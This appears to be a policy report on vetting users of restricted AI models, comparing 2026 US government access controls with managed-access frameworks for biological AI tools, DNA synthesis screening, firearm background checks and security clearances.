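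According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the framework exempts open models. The exemption makes some sense for user vetting, because nobody can control who uses a model after people download it. But it also exempts the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Some in the industry also worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

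The list of trusted partners and the process for joining it are also secret. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that by September many companies wanted to join and outsiders had little idea how the programme worked. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked in September for the framework to be published.

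The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government promptly released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) read them and found nearly everything blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

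The administration also added a separate, public pledge. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had signed a four-point plan. The plan focuses on independent audits and companies' internal controls, so it does little to help organisations learn how to become trusted partners.

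### How well the government did the job

With one letter, the government made two models unavailable to everyone within hours, which no review of individual customers could have done. It was also fairly quick to approve organisations. Officials settled a list of more than 100 in two weeks while also negotiating over safeguards, whereas Anthropic now allows itself two weeks for a single application to its middle tier. But most of these organisations were easy cases, because their identity and purpose were clear from the start. A freelance security researcher had no obvious way onto either list.

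The delay also hurt defenders, because a shutdown that cuts them off too uses up some of their head start. Fable 5 was under export controls for 18 days, or about 9% to 20% of the lead over Chinese models that Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite.

The government discloses less about its criteria for customers than the companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic at least publish who can apply and what to provide. There is a reasonable case for keeping the capability threshold secret, because a foreign developer could learn from it which skills worry the NSA. The case for keeping the customer criteria secret is much weaker, because telling a hospital what it must show to qualify reveals little. Without published criteria, applicants can't know what to prove and outsiders can't measure the government's errors. Like the companies, the government hasn't released a count of the organisations it turned down.

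The compulsory directive to Anthropic was more accountable than the voluntary request to OpenAI. The directive was drastic, but a minister signed it, it cited a law and threatened penalties, and a customer could challenge it in court. The request had no public text. If the White House maintains that it never granted permission, an organisation that officials struck off OpenAI's list has no decision to challenge. The organisation can't rely on the June order either, because the order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

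Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) raised many of these points in a letter to the administration on 3 August. They asked which officials make the decisions, under what legal authority, by what criteria, and how an affected company can respond to the evidence. They accepted that the government may need to act quickly against real risks, but asked for a framework in law so that companies and customers could predict what it would do. Anthropic similarly argued on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The senators also warned that customers, including those in allied countries, may turn to Chinese models if they can't rely on American ones.

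It is less clear that the government could do this work regularly than that it could do it once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for Congress in July, points out that the June order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear which organisations should do the technical work or with what resources. The government's visible expertise is in testing models. CAISI's researchers can judge whether a safeguard holds, but checking that a small security firm in Ohio is what it claims to be is a different task. The workload could also be much larger, since officials cleared somewhat more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5, while OpenAI's Daybreak programme alone had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September.

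Approving an organisation also leaves most of the vetting of individuals undone. Two weeks after barring all foreign nationals, Lutnick allowed access for the foreign employees of every organisation listed in his annex, as a group and without naming them. It was then up to each employer to decide which staff to trust with the model. The events of 2026 therefore provide almost no evidence of how quickly or accurately a government could vet individual applicants.

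## Judging whether the purpose is legitimate

Checks of identity and past record reveal little about what an applicant intends to do with a particular capability. Someone planning a first offence usually passes both. The checks still stop people who use false names or appear on a list, and they make approved users easier to trace.

Reviewers can't observe intent, so in practice they look for evidence of a project, such as a grant, a laboratory, colleagues who know about the work, or a client who ordered it. Most of this evidence existed before the application and involves other people, so it is harder to invent than a paragraph on a form. But it shows only that the applicant has a legitimate use for the capability. A scientist with a real vaccine grant could also be planning a harmful use.

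Biology has the most practice with this problem because its companies have long sold potentially dangerous material to customers they don't know. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily. Biologists also tend to work in institutions where funders and biosafety officers keep files on their projects, which a reviewer can check.

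### NTI's managed access framework

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins, and is based on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop.

The developer first rates the tool from 1 to 4 by how much it could help someone cause harm, for instance by designing a more dangerous variant of a virus. A tool deserves a higher rating if its developer trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything known, or if it works across many organisms. Ideally biosecurity experts would help, but Carter and Butchello accept that many developers can't get that help.

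The developer then decides how to release the tool. Anyone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass the model on. An API (a programming interface) lets people use the model while it stays on the host's computers, so the host keeps the safeguards in place and can monitor queries. The framework therefore rates API access one risk level lower than a full download.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
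|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
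| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To establish that someone is an identifiable, legitimate user, the developer runs an automated check of an email address or phone number and looks for evidence of a link to a relevant institution or group, such as an institutional email address, membership of the group or a reasonable explanation. To establish that the user has a reason for access, the developer also asks for a phone or video call or a government ID, and checks that the user belongs to the scientific community, for example through publications. To verify a specific project, it looks at evidence such as grant documents and institutional oversight, and may contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

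Only the project check really examines purpose. The checks for "a reason" mostly establish that the applicant is a scientist, who has to give an explanation only if the other evidence leaves doubt. Because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on hosted services, the framework as written would never require them to verify a project, even for a level 4 tool. That may be too lenient unless their monitoring is very good. DNA suppliers are stricter. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, they often want documents about the institution and a signed approval from its biosafety officer, according to Carter and Butchello.

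Carter and Butchello also warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than software, to weigh the evidence. That requires staff, and a small academic team with high turnover may struggle to maintain even the simplest checks. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that host many tools and vet users for all of them. The people running a platform built around one funder or research collaboration would already know many of its users.

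### Know Your Scientist

A month later, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, proposed a scheme for the same kind of tool that relies more heavily on institutions. They took the idea from banks' anti-money-laundering controls. It has three tiers, which work together as layers of defence:

- Tier I: a research institution vouches for its own researchers and takes responsibility for vetting them.
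- Tier II: the organisation hosting the model screens its outputs, by comparing designed sequences with known ones and estimating what they would do.
- Tier III: the host monitors each user over time for behaviour that doesn't fit the research they declared.

Feldman and colleagues emphasise vetting the person because they think output screening is weak in biology. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do, so a harmful design that resembles nothing known may pass Tier II. Tier III could still catch its designer, but not if the declared research is as vague as "protein engineering".

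Hosts could adopt the scheme through their terms of service, without a new law. Feldman and colleagues would have the government set the rules on who is barred and institutions make the daily decisions, much as the US already does for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Federal research funders could also make vetting a condition of their grants. For the riskiest models, a federal body could vet individual researchers too, ideally as a second review after the university's. Feldman and colleagues consider this the most rigorous option but probably the hardest, because it needs dedicated funding and lasting administrative capacity.

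They concede that a state could set up a front institution, and that an insider with a genuine post could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. They also leave each host to set its own review times, appeals process and criteria for trusting an institution. The hardest part of the design is therefore still missing, because those criteria largely determine whether a voucher is worth anything.

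### How DNA companies check their customers

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send in. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes the usual workflow. The company verifies identity and basic legitimacy when a customer opens an account, and checks the shipping and payment details when an order arrives. It also screens the order for "sequences of concern", which could help someone build a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If it finds one, it checks whether the customer is legitimate and what the DNA is for. Under earlier US guidance, described in IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, companies should also compare every customer with government lists of barred parties and look for red flags.

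*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent international, British, American and industry standards and finds that they all require every customer to prove their identity, but require only those who order sequences of concern to show a legitimate use. An AI company could do the same by asking about purpose only when a user reaches a protected topic, as Wybitul proposes.

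The division keeps costs down. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a figure of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking legitimacy. If that is an average over all orders, each order that needs a follow-up costs far more to check, for example £95 if one in a hundred needs one. The main expense is expert time. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says that screening tools are fairly cheap and human review costs more, and many of the comments on US guidance summarised in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost. To save time, the updated guidance recommends that customers declare sequences of concern and send proof of legitimacy with the order. Applicants for a restricted AI tier are more like flagged orders than ordinary ones, so an AI company should budget for the higher cost of a follow-up.

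The US government has relied mainly on DNA suppliers to attest to their own screening. A policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026 replaces this with outside verification. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, use a screener that NIST has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violations can bring an immediate loss of funding and a ban of up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

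Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy. A Senate bill introduced in January, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In a press release from Senator Cotton's office, Senator Amy Klobuchar said the bill would ensure that companies know their customers and "how they will use genetic material". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House one and pass the result.

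The UK's screening guidance has broader coverage but less force. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the UK, whoever funds them, but it is only guidance. Binding law covers a narrower area. Users must comply with a 2001 anti-terrorism act when they handle synthetic DNA related to listed pathogens and toxins, according to a survey by the UK science ministry (DSIT) and RAND Europe. In August 2026, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* reported that Britain planned to tighten control of AI in gene synthesis.

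### What tests of DNA companies found

Published tests suggest that voluntary checks left large gaps. In one, 36 of 38 companies shipped DNA fragments that together would have been enough to make the 1918 influenza virus. That total doesn't show how often the sequence check failed and how often the customer check did. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes ordering a short fragment of the Ebola genome, which was shipped to a coworking office without any questions. One order is weak evidence about the industry, but it's worrying that the address didn't prompt a question.

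A better test would vary the customer as well as the sequence. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a design for 2024 and 2025 in which customers with different attributes order sequences of different risk, and testers study how companies screen and follow up. AI companies could test their own purpose review similarly by sending reviewers a mix of sound applications and invented ones with known faults. They would then count how many faulty applications were approved and how many sound ones were refused.

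*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. A supplier could do both and still be poor at judging why a customer wants the DNA.

### Vouching in hard cases

Vouching suits a salaried scientist at a university with a good biosafety office much better than it suits an independent researcher. Suppose a virologist has left her university and now analyses published genomes at home. Her publications show that she is a scientist, so under NTI's framework she could probably use a level 4 tool through an API. Downloading it would be harder, because no institution oversees her project. Carter and Butchello mention sponsorship within a research community as one way to support a claim of legitimacy, and a former colleague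 may well know her work. But a university gains little by vouching for an outsider, and under penalties like those in the new DNA policy it could lose its funding if she misused the tool.

At a two-person start-up, the founders would be vouching for themselves. A website and a company registration prove little, since a front company would have both. The reviewer needs to hear from someone outside the firm who has examined the work, such as a public funder, a specialist investor or the biosafety committee of a shared laboratory. A minimum company age, such as the one year Anthropic requires of small security firms without other credentials, slows fraudsters but also excludes honest new firms.

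A doctoral student has a university email address but may have no publications, and the university's central office may know only that she is enrolled. Her supervisor can confirm the project in a few minutes. A useful voucher would therefore name the supervisor and the project, and expire when the project ends. But the supervisor also wants the project's results, and so may sign without much thought.

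The most difficult case is a university with a weak compliance office, because its vouchers look the same as those from other universities. Suppose there is a 2% chance that any given institution signs whatever its staff submit. If a developer accepts vouchers from 100 institutions, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A malicious applicant would still need a post there, which limits the damage, but stricter checks at the other institutions wouldn't help. The developer could phone the named supervisor in a sample of cases and stop accepting vouchers from institutions that fail this check.

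Compliance offices may soon have less time for each case. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the new US policy on synthetic DNA to add a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. If AI companies also ask these officers to vouch for users, and nobody pays for more staff, many of the signatures will be very weak evidence that a user's purpose is legitimate.

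### Who should judge purpose

The people closest to the work are best placed to say whether a project exists and needs the capability. In biology, this is usually a supervisor or employer. In hacking, it is often the owner of the system being tested, who can confirm that a freelance researcher has permission to attack it. These people shouldn't have the final say, because they may benefit from the access and don't see the prompts. The AI company should decide whether the capability fits the project, and later whether the applicant's use of it does too. It also needs reviewers with the expertise to assess a project directly when nobody can vouch for the applicant.

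A government check would add little to the understanding of the project, but it could make vouchers more reliable. Intelligence agencies may know that an institute is a front, and a funding agency can confirm that a grant exists and covers the work described. The government can also penalise false vouchers and test the offices that issue them, as NIST will test DNA suppliers. If companies report suspicious applicants to one authority, it can notice an applicant whom several companies have rejected. DNA companies can't easily do this among themselves because they generally promise not to share customers' information with third parties, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

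Some comments in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* suggested that the government prescreen customers or keep a list of approved ones. This would save companies from repeating the same checks, but approving a customer doesn't show that their next project is legitimate.

A government review of purpose would also deter some honest users. Interviewees told Carter and Butchello that foreign scientists might find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers fear funding cuts or intimidation if they reveal what they work on. Officials would learn less about anyone's research if they answered only narrow questions, such as whether a grant is real or an institute is a known front.

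## Fast government record checks: evidence from firearms

The US government already runs millions of narrow checks on private firms' customers each year. When someone wants to buy a gun from a licensed dealer, the dealer asks the government whether the law bars that person from having one, and usually gets an answer within minutes.

### How the dealer and the FBI divide the work

The buyer fills in a federal form and shows photo ID. The dealer then sends the buyer's name and description to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs, though some states handle their own checks. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), the system searches an index of criminal histories, the National Crime Information Center (which includes warrants and protection orders), and separate files on people barred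 from having guns. If a record seems to match, the FBI checks whether it belongs to the buyer and whether it disqualifies them.

The dealer verifies the buyer's identity, and the FBI checks the buyer's record. The FBI tells the dealer only "proceed", "delayed" or "denied", so the dealer never sees the record. Congress made most of the decision in advance by listing who can't have a gun, such as people with a felony conviction. Buyers don't have to say what the gun is for, and nobody reviews their purpose.

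The system processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from 26.8 million in 2024, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). Many of these checks were not for sales, because states also use the system to check people who apply for or hold a permit to carry a gun, according to SGB Media. NSSF (2025), the gun industry's trade association, excluded those checks and counted about 15.2 million for retail sales in 2024. The FBI completes more than 90% of its checks immediately, according to the gun-control group Everytown, which cites the FBI's report for 2022.

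The FBI denied 116,587 transactions in 2023. That figure covers only the checks the FBI ran itself, so dividing it by the national total of checks would make denials look rarer than they are.

After an approval, the FBI must destroy the buyer's identifying details within 24 hours and nearly everything else about the check within 90 days, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The dealer keeps the form. This lets the government run millions of checks without building a list of gun owners.

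Until recently, dealers couldn't use the system to check their own staff. Parsons (2026), in *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*, reports that from 27 November 2026 a new FBI rule lets them check any employee or contractor who handles guns. Outsiders got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, so AI companies could use a similar service to check contractors who have access to a restricted model.

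### What happens when the answer is late

If the FBI hasn't sent a denial by the end of the third business day, federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun. The dealer may choose to wait longer, and some states require it. The FBI keeps working on the case until it has to purge the file. If it hasn't reached an answer by then, the check never establishes whether the buyer was allowed a gun.

The best-known failure of this rule came in 2015. In April, a 21-year-old man tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina, and the FBI delayed the sale because his record showed a drug arrest. He had admitted possessing the drug, which was enough to disqualify him. But the record named the wrong arresting agency, and the FBI examiner never obtained the police report, FBI director James Comey said that July. The dealer sold him the pistol after the three days had passed. In June, he murdered nine people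 at a church in Charleston.

Gun-control groups call the rule the "Charleston loophole". One of them, Giffords, cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that nearly a third of gun denials for domestic violence misdemeanours from 2006 to 2015 took longer than three business days. These delays often occur because an examiner has to ask a local court or police force for an old file and wait for a reply. The industry rejects the label. NSSF's *Delayed NICS Transfers & the Fallacy of the "Charleston Loophole"* (2021) describes the three days as extra research time that the FBI needs in only a few cases.

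In 2023, the FBI issued 3,139 denials that might have come after the dealer had already handed over the gun, or about 2.7% of all its denials that year. Both sides can find support in these figures, because the share is small but each such denial could require federal agents to find an armed person and take the gun back.

Slow checks also harm honest buyers. In June 2026 Harmeet Dhillon, a senior Justice Department official, challenged Virginia's state police over delays that could violate the constitutional right to own a gun (Curtis, 2026, *AAG Harmeet Dhillon Puts the Virginia State Police on Notice*). That right helps explain why American law allows a sale when the government misses its deadline. Without a deadline, an agency could block a lawful purchase by never replying.

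A deadline also needs a rule for outages. In November 2026 a hack of the National Crime Information Center stopped gun checks in Washington state, according to *Hackers Target FBI Database Used to Vet Gun Buyers* (Edwards, 2026). If a database fails and the deadline still applies, approval by default clears everyone whose check is unfinished when it passes.

### What the check misses

The check can only find records that agencies have submitted. In 2017 a former airman killed more than two dozen people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, with a rifle he had bought from a dealer after passing the check. A military court had convicted him of domestic assault years earlier. The Air Force never sent the conviction to the FBI, so faster software wouldn't have helped.

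Poor records also lead to false denials. In 2023 the FBI received 22,615 challenges to denials and overturned 6,263, about a third of those it resolved by the end of the year. In 27% of the overturned cases, fingerprints showed that the record belonged to someone else. In another 22%, a state's record was incomplete. For example, it might show an arrest but not that the court had dismissed the case.

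Someone who can't pass the check can send a friend who can. This is a crime, and the form asks buyers whether they are buying for themselves. But the FBI checks only the person named on the form. A dealer may notice a customer taking instructions by phone. After the sale, neither the dealer nor the FBI sees who uses the gun.

Many gun sales don't go through the system. Federal law doesn't require a check when a private individual sells a gun, though 21 states and the District of Columbia extend checks to most private handgun sales, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Politics also affects how many sales the system covers. In its 2027 budget, the White House Office of Management and Budget supports efforts to reverse earlier rules that it describes as "requiring near-universal background checks".

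A refused buyer who turns to a private seller runs little risk of prosecution for the first attempt. Federal agents received 9,009 cases for investigation in 2023, and 14 had led to an indictment by the end of the year. The FBI must now tell local police about a denial within 24 hours, but the police don't have to act on it.

### Do licences work better than checks at the counter?

Some states require a permit to buy a gun. The applicant usually goes to the police or another local authority, which may take fingerprints, require safety training and spend weeks on the decision. Fingerprints should prevent many of the cases of mistaken identity that the FBI now corrects on appeal. Having to face a police officer may also deter someone buying for a friend.

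Researchers have tested permit laws by comparing states, and one of the largest estimated effects is for Connecticut's 1995 law. The study compared Connecticut with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states, with the weights *wⱼ* chosen so that the average resembles Connecticut before the law. The estimated effect in a later year is *Y* − Σ *wⱼYⱼ*, where *Y* is Connecticut's homicide rate and *Yⱼ* is the rate in comparison state *j*.

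*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, reports an estimated 40% fall in Connecticut's firearm homicides, based on 39 comparison states and data from 1984 to 2005. A simpler comparison of the change in Connecticut with the change elsewhere found a smaller fall. To see whether chance could explain the result, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other states as if it had passed the law. Even if Connecticut's fall were the largest among the 40 states, there would be a one in 40 chance of that happening by luck.

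Missouri did the opposite and repealed its permit law in 2007. Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) compared it with other states, adjusting for factors such as poverty and policing. They estimated that the repeal raised firearm homicides by 23%, based on death certificates up to 2010, and murders of all kinds by 16%, based on police data up to 2012.

Comparisons like these depend on how well the other states stand in for the one that changed its law. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, a study of suicides among young people, built its synthetic Missouri from up to 11 states. The synthetic state matched the real one well for adolescents. But among young adults, Missouri's non-firearm suicide rate was already higher than the synthetic state's in 2006, the year before the repeal, so something other than the repeal of the permit law must have caused that difference.

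California's results are less encouraging. In 1991 the state extended checks to nearly all gun sales, including private ones, and barred people with recent convictions for certain violent misdemeanours. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) compared California with a synthetic control drawn from 32 states and found no net change in firearm homicides over the next ten years. Firearm suicides fell, but suicides by other means fell by a similar amount, so the law probably wasn't the cause. The study doesn't show whether the checks themselves were ineffective or private sellers ignored them.

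*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, a comparison across states, found similar results. It linked permit laws for all guns to 18.3% fewer firearm homicides, with a 95% confidence interval from 32.0% fewer to 1.9% fewer. Universal checks without a permit requirement were associated with 3.7% more firearm homicides, but the interval was 5.3% fewer to 13.6% more, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or none. Permit laws had no association with homicides committed without guns, which makes it somewhat more likely that the laws themselves reduced firearm homicides.

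The research organisation RAND has graded this evidence for a decade. For its fifth edition, RAND (2026) drew on 207 studies and became more confident that permit laws may reduce homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND still rates the evidence for these laws only "limited". RAND gives a higher grade, "moderate", to the evidence that dealer checks reduce firearm homicides, and to the evidence that extending checks to private sales reduces homicides overall.

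The grades measure confidence in an effect, not its size, so they don't show that dealer checks save more lives than permits. Much of the uncertainty is hard to remove because there are only 50 states to compare and homicides are rare enough that ordinary variation can hide a real effect, as RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains. I think record checks probably help and a permit may add something, though nobody can say which part of the permit process would be responsible.

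### When the police use their judgement

Britain gives its police more discretion. Anyone who wants a shotgun applies to the local force, which can consider their conduct, health and references as well as any convictions. A careful officer can therefore refuse someone who would pass a check against any fixed list.

In 2017 Devon and Cornwall Police licensed Jake Davison to own a shotgun. They took away the gun and his certificate after he assaulted two people in a park, but gave both back in July 2021. A month later he shot five people dead in Keyham, a district of Plymouth. The police had dealt with the assaults through a scheme that avoids prosecution, so a check for convictions wouldn't have revealed the assaults. The licensing staff knew about them anyway, but misjudged the risk he posed.

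The inquest jury found that staff had misapplied the force's risk matrix, a tool for scoring how dangerous an applicant is. As a result, no manager who was senior enough made or approved the decision, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Inquest concludes into Keyham shootings*. The jury also blamed poor supervision and the lack of accredited national training. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Preventing Future Deaths*, witnesses admitted under questioning that the force's licensing system was a "dangerous shambles".

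Some of the problems went beyond one police force. 3PB's *Wide-ranging Prevention of Future Death Reports issued following the Plymouth Shootings Inquests* lists the coroner's concerns, including that referees had no guidance on what to look for and that doctors had no legal duty to mark gun owners' medical records. Licence fees also didn't cover the system's costs, so licensing departments risked having too few trained staff. The jury found that the government had failed to implement a recommendation from Lord Cullen's 1996 report, according to UK Inquest Law Blog's *"Root and branch reform" of firearms legislation and training required*.

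We can't judge from one disaster how often British police get these decisions right, and there is no count of the killings that refusals prevented. But the disaster does show that more information and discretion are not enough. Officials also need training, time and a second person to approve risky cases. An AI company that hires a few reviewers to read thousands of applications could run into the same problem.

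### What AI access could borrow

The most useful feature of gun checks to copy is the limited reply. After checking an applicant's identity, an AI company could send the verified details to a government service and receive one of the three replies a gun dealer gets. The company would benefit from official files without reading them, and the government wouldn't need to see any prompts. If the company has checked a passport, it could also send the passport number, which should cause fewer mix-ups than relying on a name and description.

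The law should also define the grounds for refusal. A refused gun buyer can win an appeal by showing that the record belongs to someone else, or that a court has since restored their rights. Such appeals work only because the law specifies which records bar a purchase. An organisation that officials rejected for the GPT-5.6 preview had no published criteria to argue against.

The drawback of fixed grounds is that officials can't refuse someone on suspicion alone. Being on the US terrorist watchlist doesn't by itself bar a person from buying a gun. A hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service may have no criminal record, and would then get a "proceed" within minutes. So a fast record check is better suited to the lower tiers of access than to a model that can be used to attack power grids.

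A deadline would stop officials from refusing people by not replying, but a missed deadline need not lead to full approval. For basic defensive work, a company could grant access when the time runs out and watch the account more closely until the answer arrives. For the most dangerous tier, the company could withhold access while the case goes to a named senior official who must decide or explain the delay. Anthropic already does something similar when it gives applicants a lower tier while they wait for a higher one.

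### Where AI differs from guns

Lawmakers can draw on a long history of gun violence when deciding which records should disqualify a buyer, but few people are known to have misused AI so far. Suppose investigators identified 20 people who had misused a restricted model, and two of them had a fraud conviction. The true share of all misusers with a fraud conviction could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. That range is too wide to establish whether a fraud conviction makes misuse more likely.

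Copying the list of people barred from owning guns would exclude a security researcher with an old drug conviction, who may pose no more risk than anyone else. A conviction for extortion or computer intrusion is more relevant, but some respected security professionals broke into systems when they were young. Until there is better evidence, a short list of serious and recent offences is easier to defend than a long one.

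The other big difference is that an AI company can withdraw access. Federal agents have to track down a gun that a dealer sold too soon, whereas a company can disable an account in seconds. Delays still matter because the company can't take back an exploit that the user has already copied, but it can limit what the user gets while the check is pending.

Because an AI company can withdraw access, it is also worth rechecking users after they are approved. Some states regularly run the names of gun carry-permit holders through NICS, although someone who buys a gun at a shop may never be checked again. An AI company could similarly resubmit its approved users every month and suspend anyone with a new disqualifying conviction. The government could still delete its copy of the users' details after each answer, as long as the company kept a record of which verified person held each account.

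## Deep government investigation: evidence from security clearances

The US government runs background investigations to protect its secrets from people whom a record check would miss, such as a foreign spy with no convictions. Investigators question applicants and people who know them. Applicants who pass can receive a security clearance, which makes them eligible to see classified information up to a certain level, usually Secret or Top Secret.

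### How someone gets a clearance

People can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a company with a classified contract, sponsors them for a job that requires one. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime, and investigators check the answers.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting*, the agency that initiates an investigation decides which type the applicant needs. DCSA then starts automated record checks and assigns fieldwork, mostly interviews and visits to courts or police forces to see their files.

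Fieldwork costs much more than checking records. In DCSA's (2025) price list for the year starting in October 2026, a search of the FBI's crime database costs $6, an interview with one person who knows the applicant costs $424, and a detailed interview with the applicant costs $1,139. An investigation for a Secret clearance relies mainly on records and costs $455. One for Top Secret involves many more interviews and costs $5,890.

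An adjudicator, an official trained to judge these cases, then reads the file. The national adjudicative guidelines list 13 areas of concern, including foreign influence, money problems and misuse of computers. Unlike the list of people barred from buying guns, they leave most cases to judgement. Someone who fell into debt after losing a job and has since repaid it may well pass, but may not if they hid the debt. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. Applicants must also wait for a decision even if it is late, whereas a gun dealer can go ahead with a sale if the FBI is late.

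### Need-to-know, the second test

A clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to read a particular document. Whoever holds the information must also judge that the person needs it for their official work, a requirement called need-to-know. For example, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies North Korean missiles has no right to read the name of an informant in Iran. Some people with clearances currently see nothing classified, and the Defense Department counts them separately.

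The AI equivalent of need-to-know is purpose review. The government could investigate an engineer for months without learning whether she will use an exploit-writing model on her employer's software or on a bank's, so each project would still need review even after its users were cleared.

### How long it takes, and how many people have one

The official times come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming the system. The report's moderate-risk and high-risk categories roughly match Secret and Top Secret, though they include some sensitive jobs without access to secrets. Contractors' employees, who most resemble people applying to use high-risk AI, wait longer, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers.

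| Measure | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision, April to June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |
| Investigation alone, all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process, contractors' employees, mid-2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

The government-wide time for high-risk cases has fallen from 220 days in mid-2025, though the target is 75. Contractors' times have risen since the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, when they were 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Adjudication is now the slowest stage for contractors, taking 126 of the 243 days, compared with 97 for the investigation. Hiring more investigators would therefore not remove most of the wait.

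Older timeliness figures may be unreliable. GAO checked timeliness data from 2024 and found 86% of it inaccurate, mostly because the calculation method was wrong and made the process look faster than it was. Officials say they corrected the method for data from the 2025 fiscal year onwards.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of new staff start work before the final decision, on a preliminary one based on a clean questionnaire, fingerprints and the most useful record checks. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data.

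The backlog was about 725,000 cases in April 2018, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). It is much smaller now, but the council's figures for the same quarter of 2026 differ, with 121,000 cases in the main report and more than 152,000 in the supplement. Both documents show the backlog rising.

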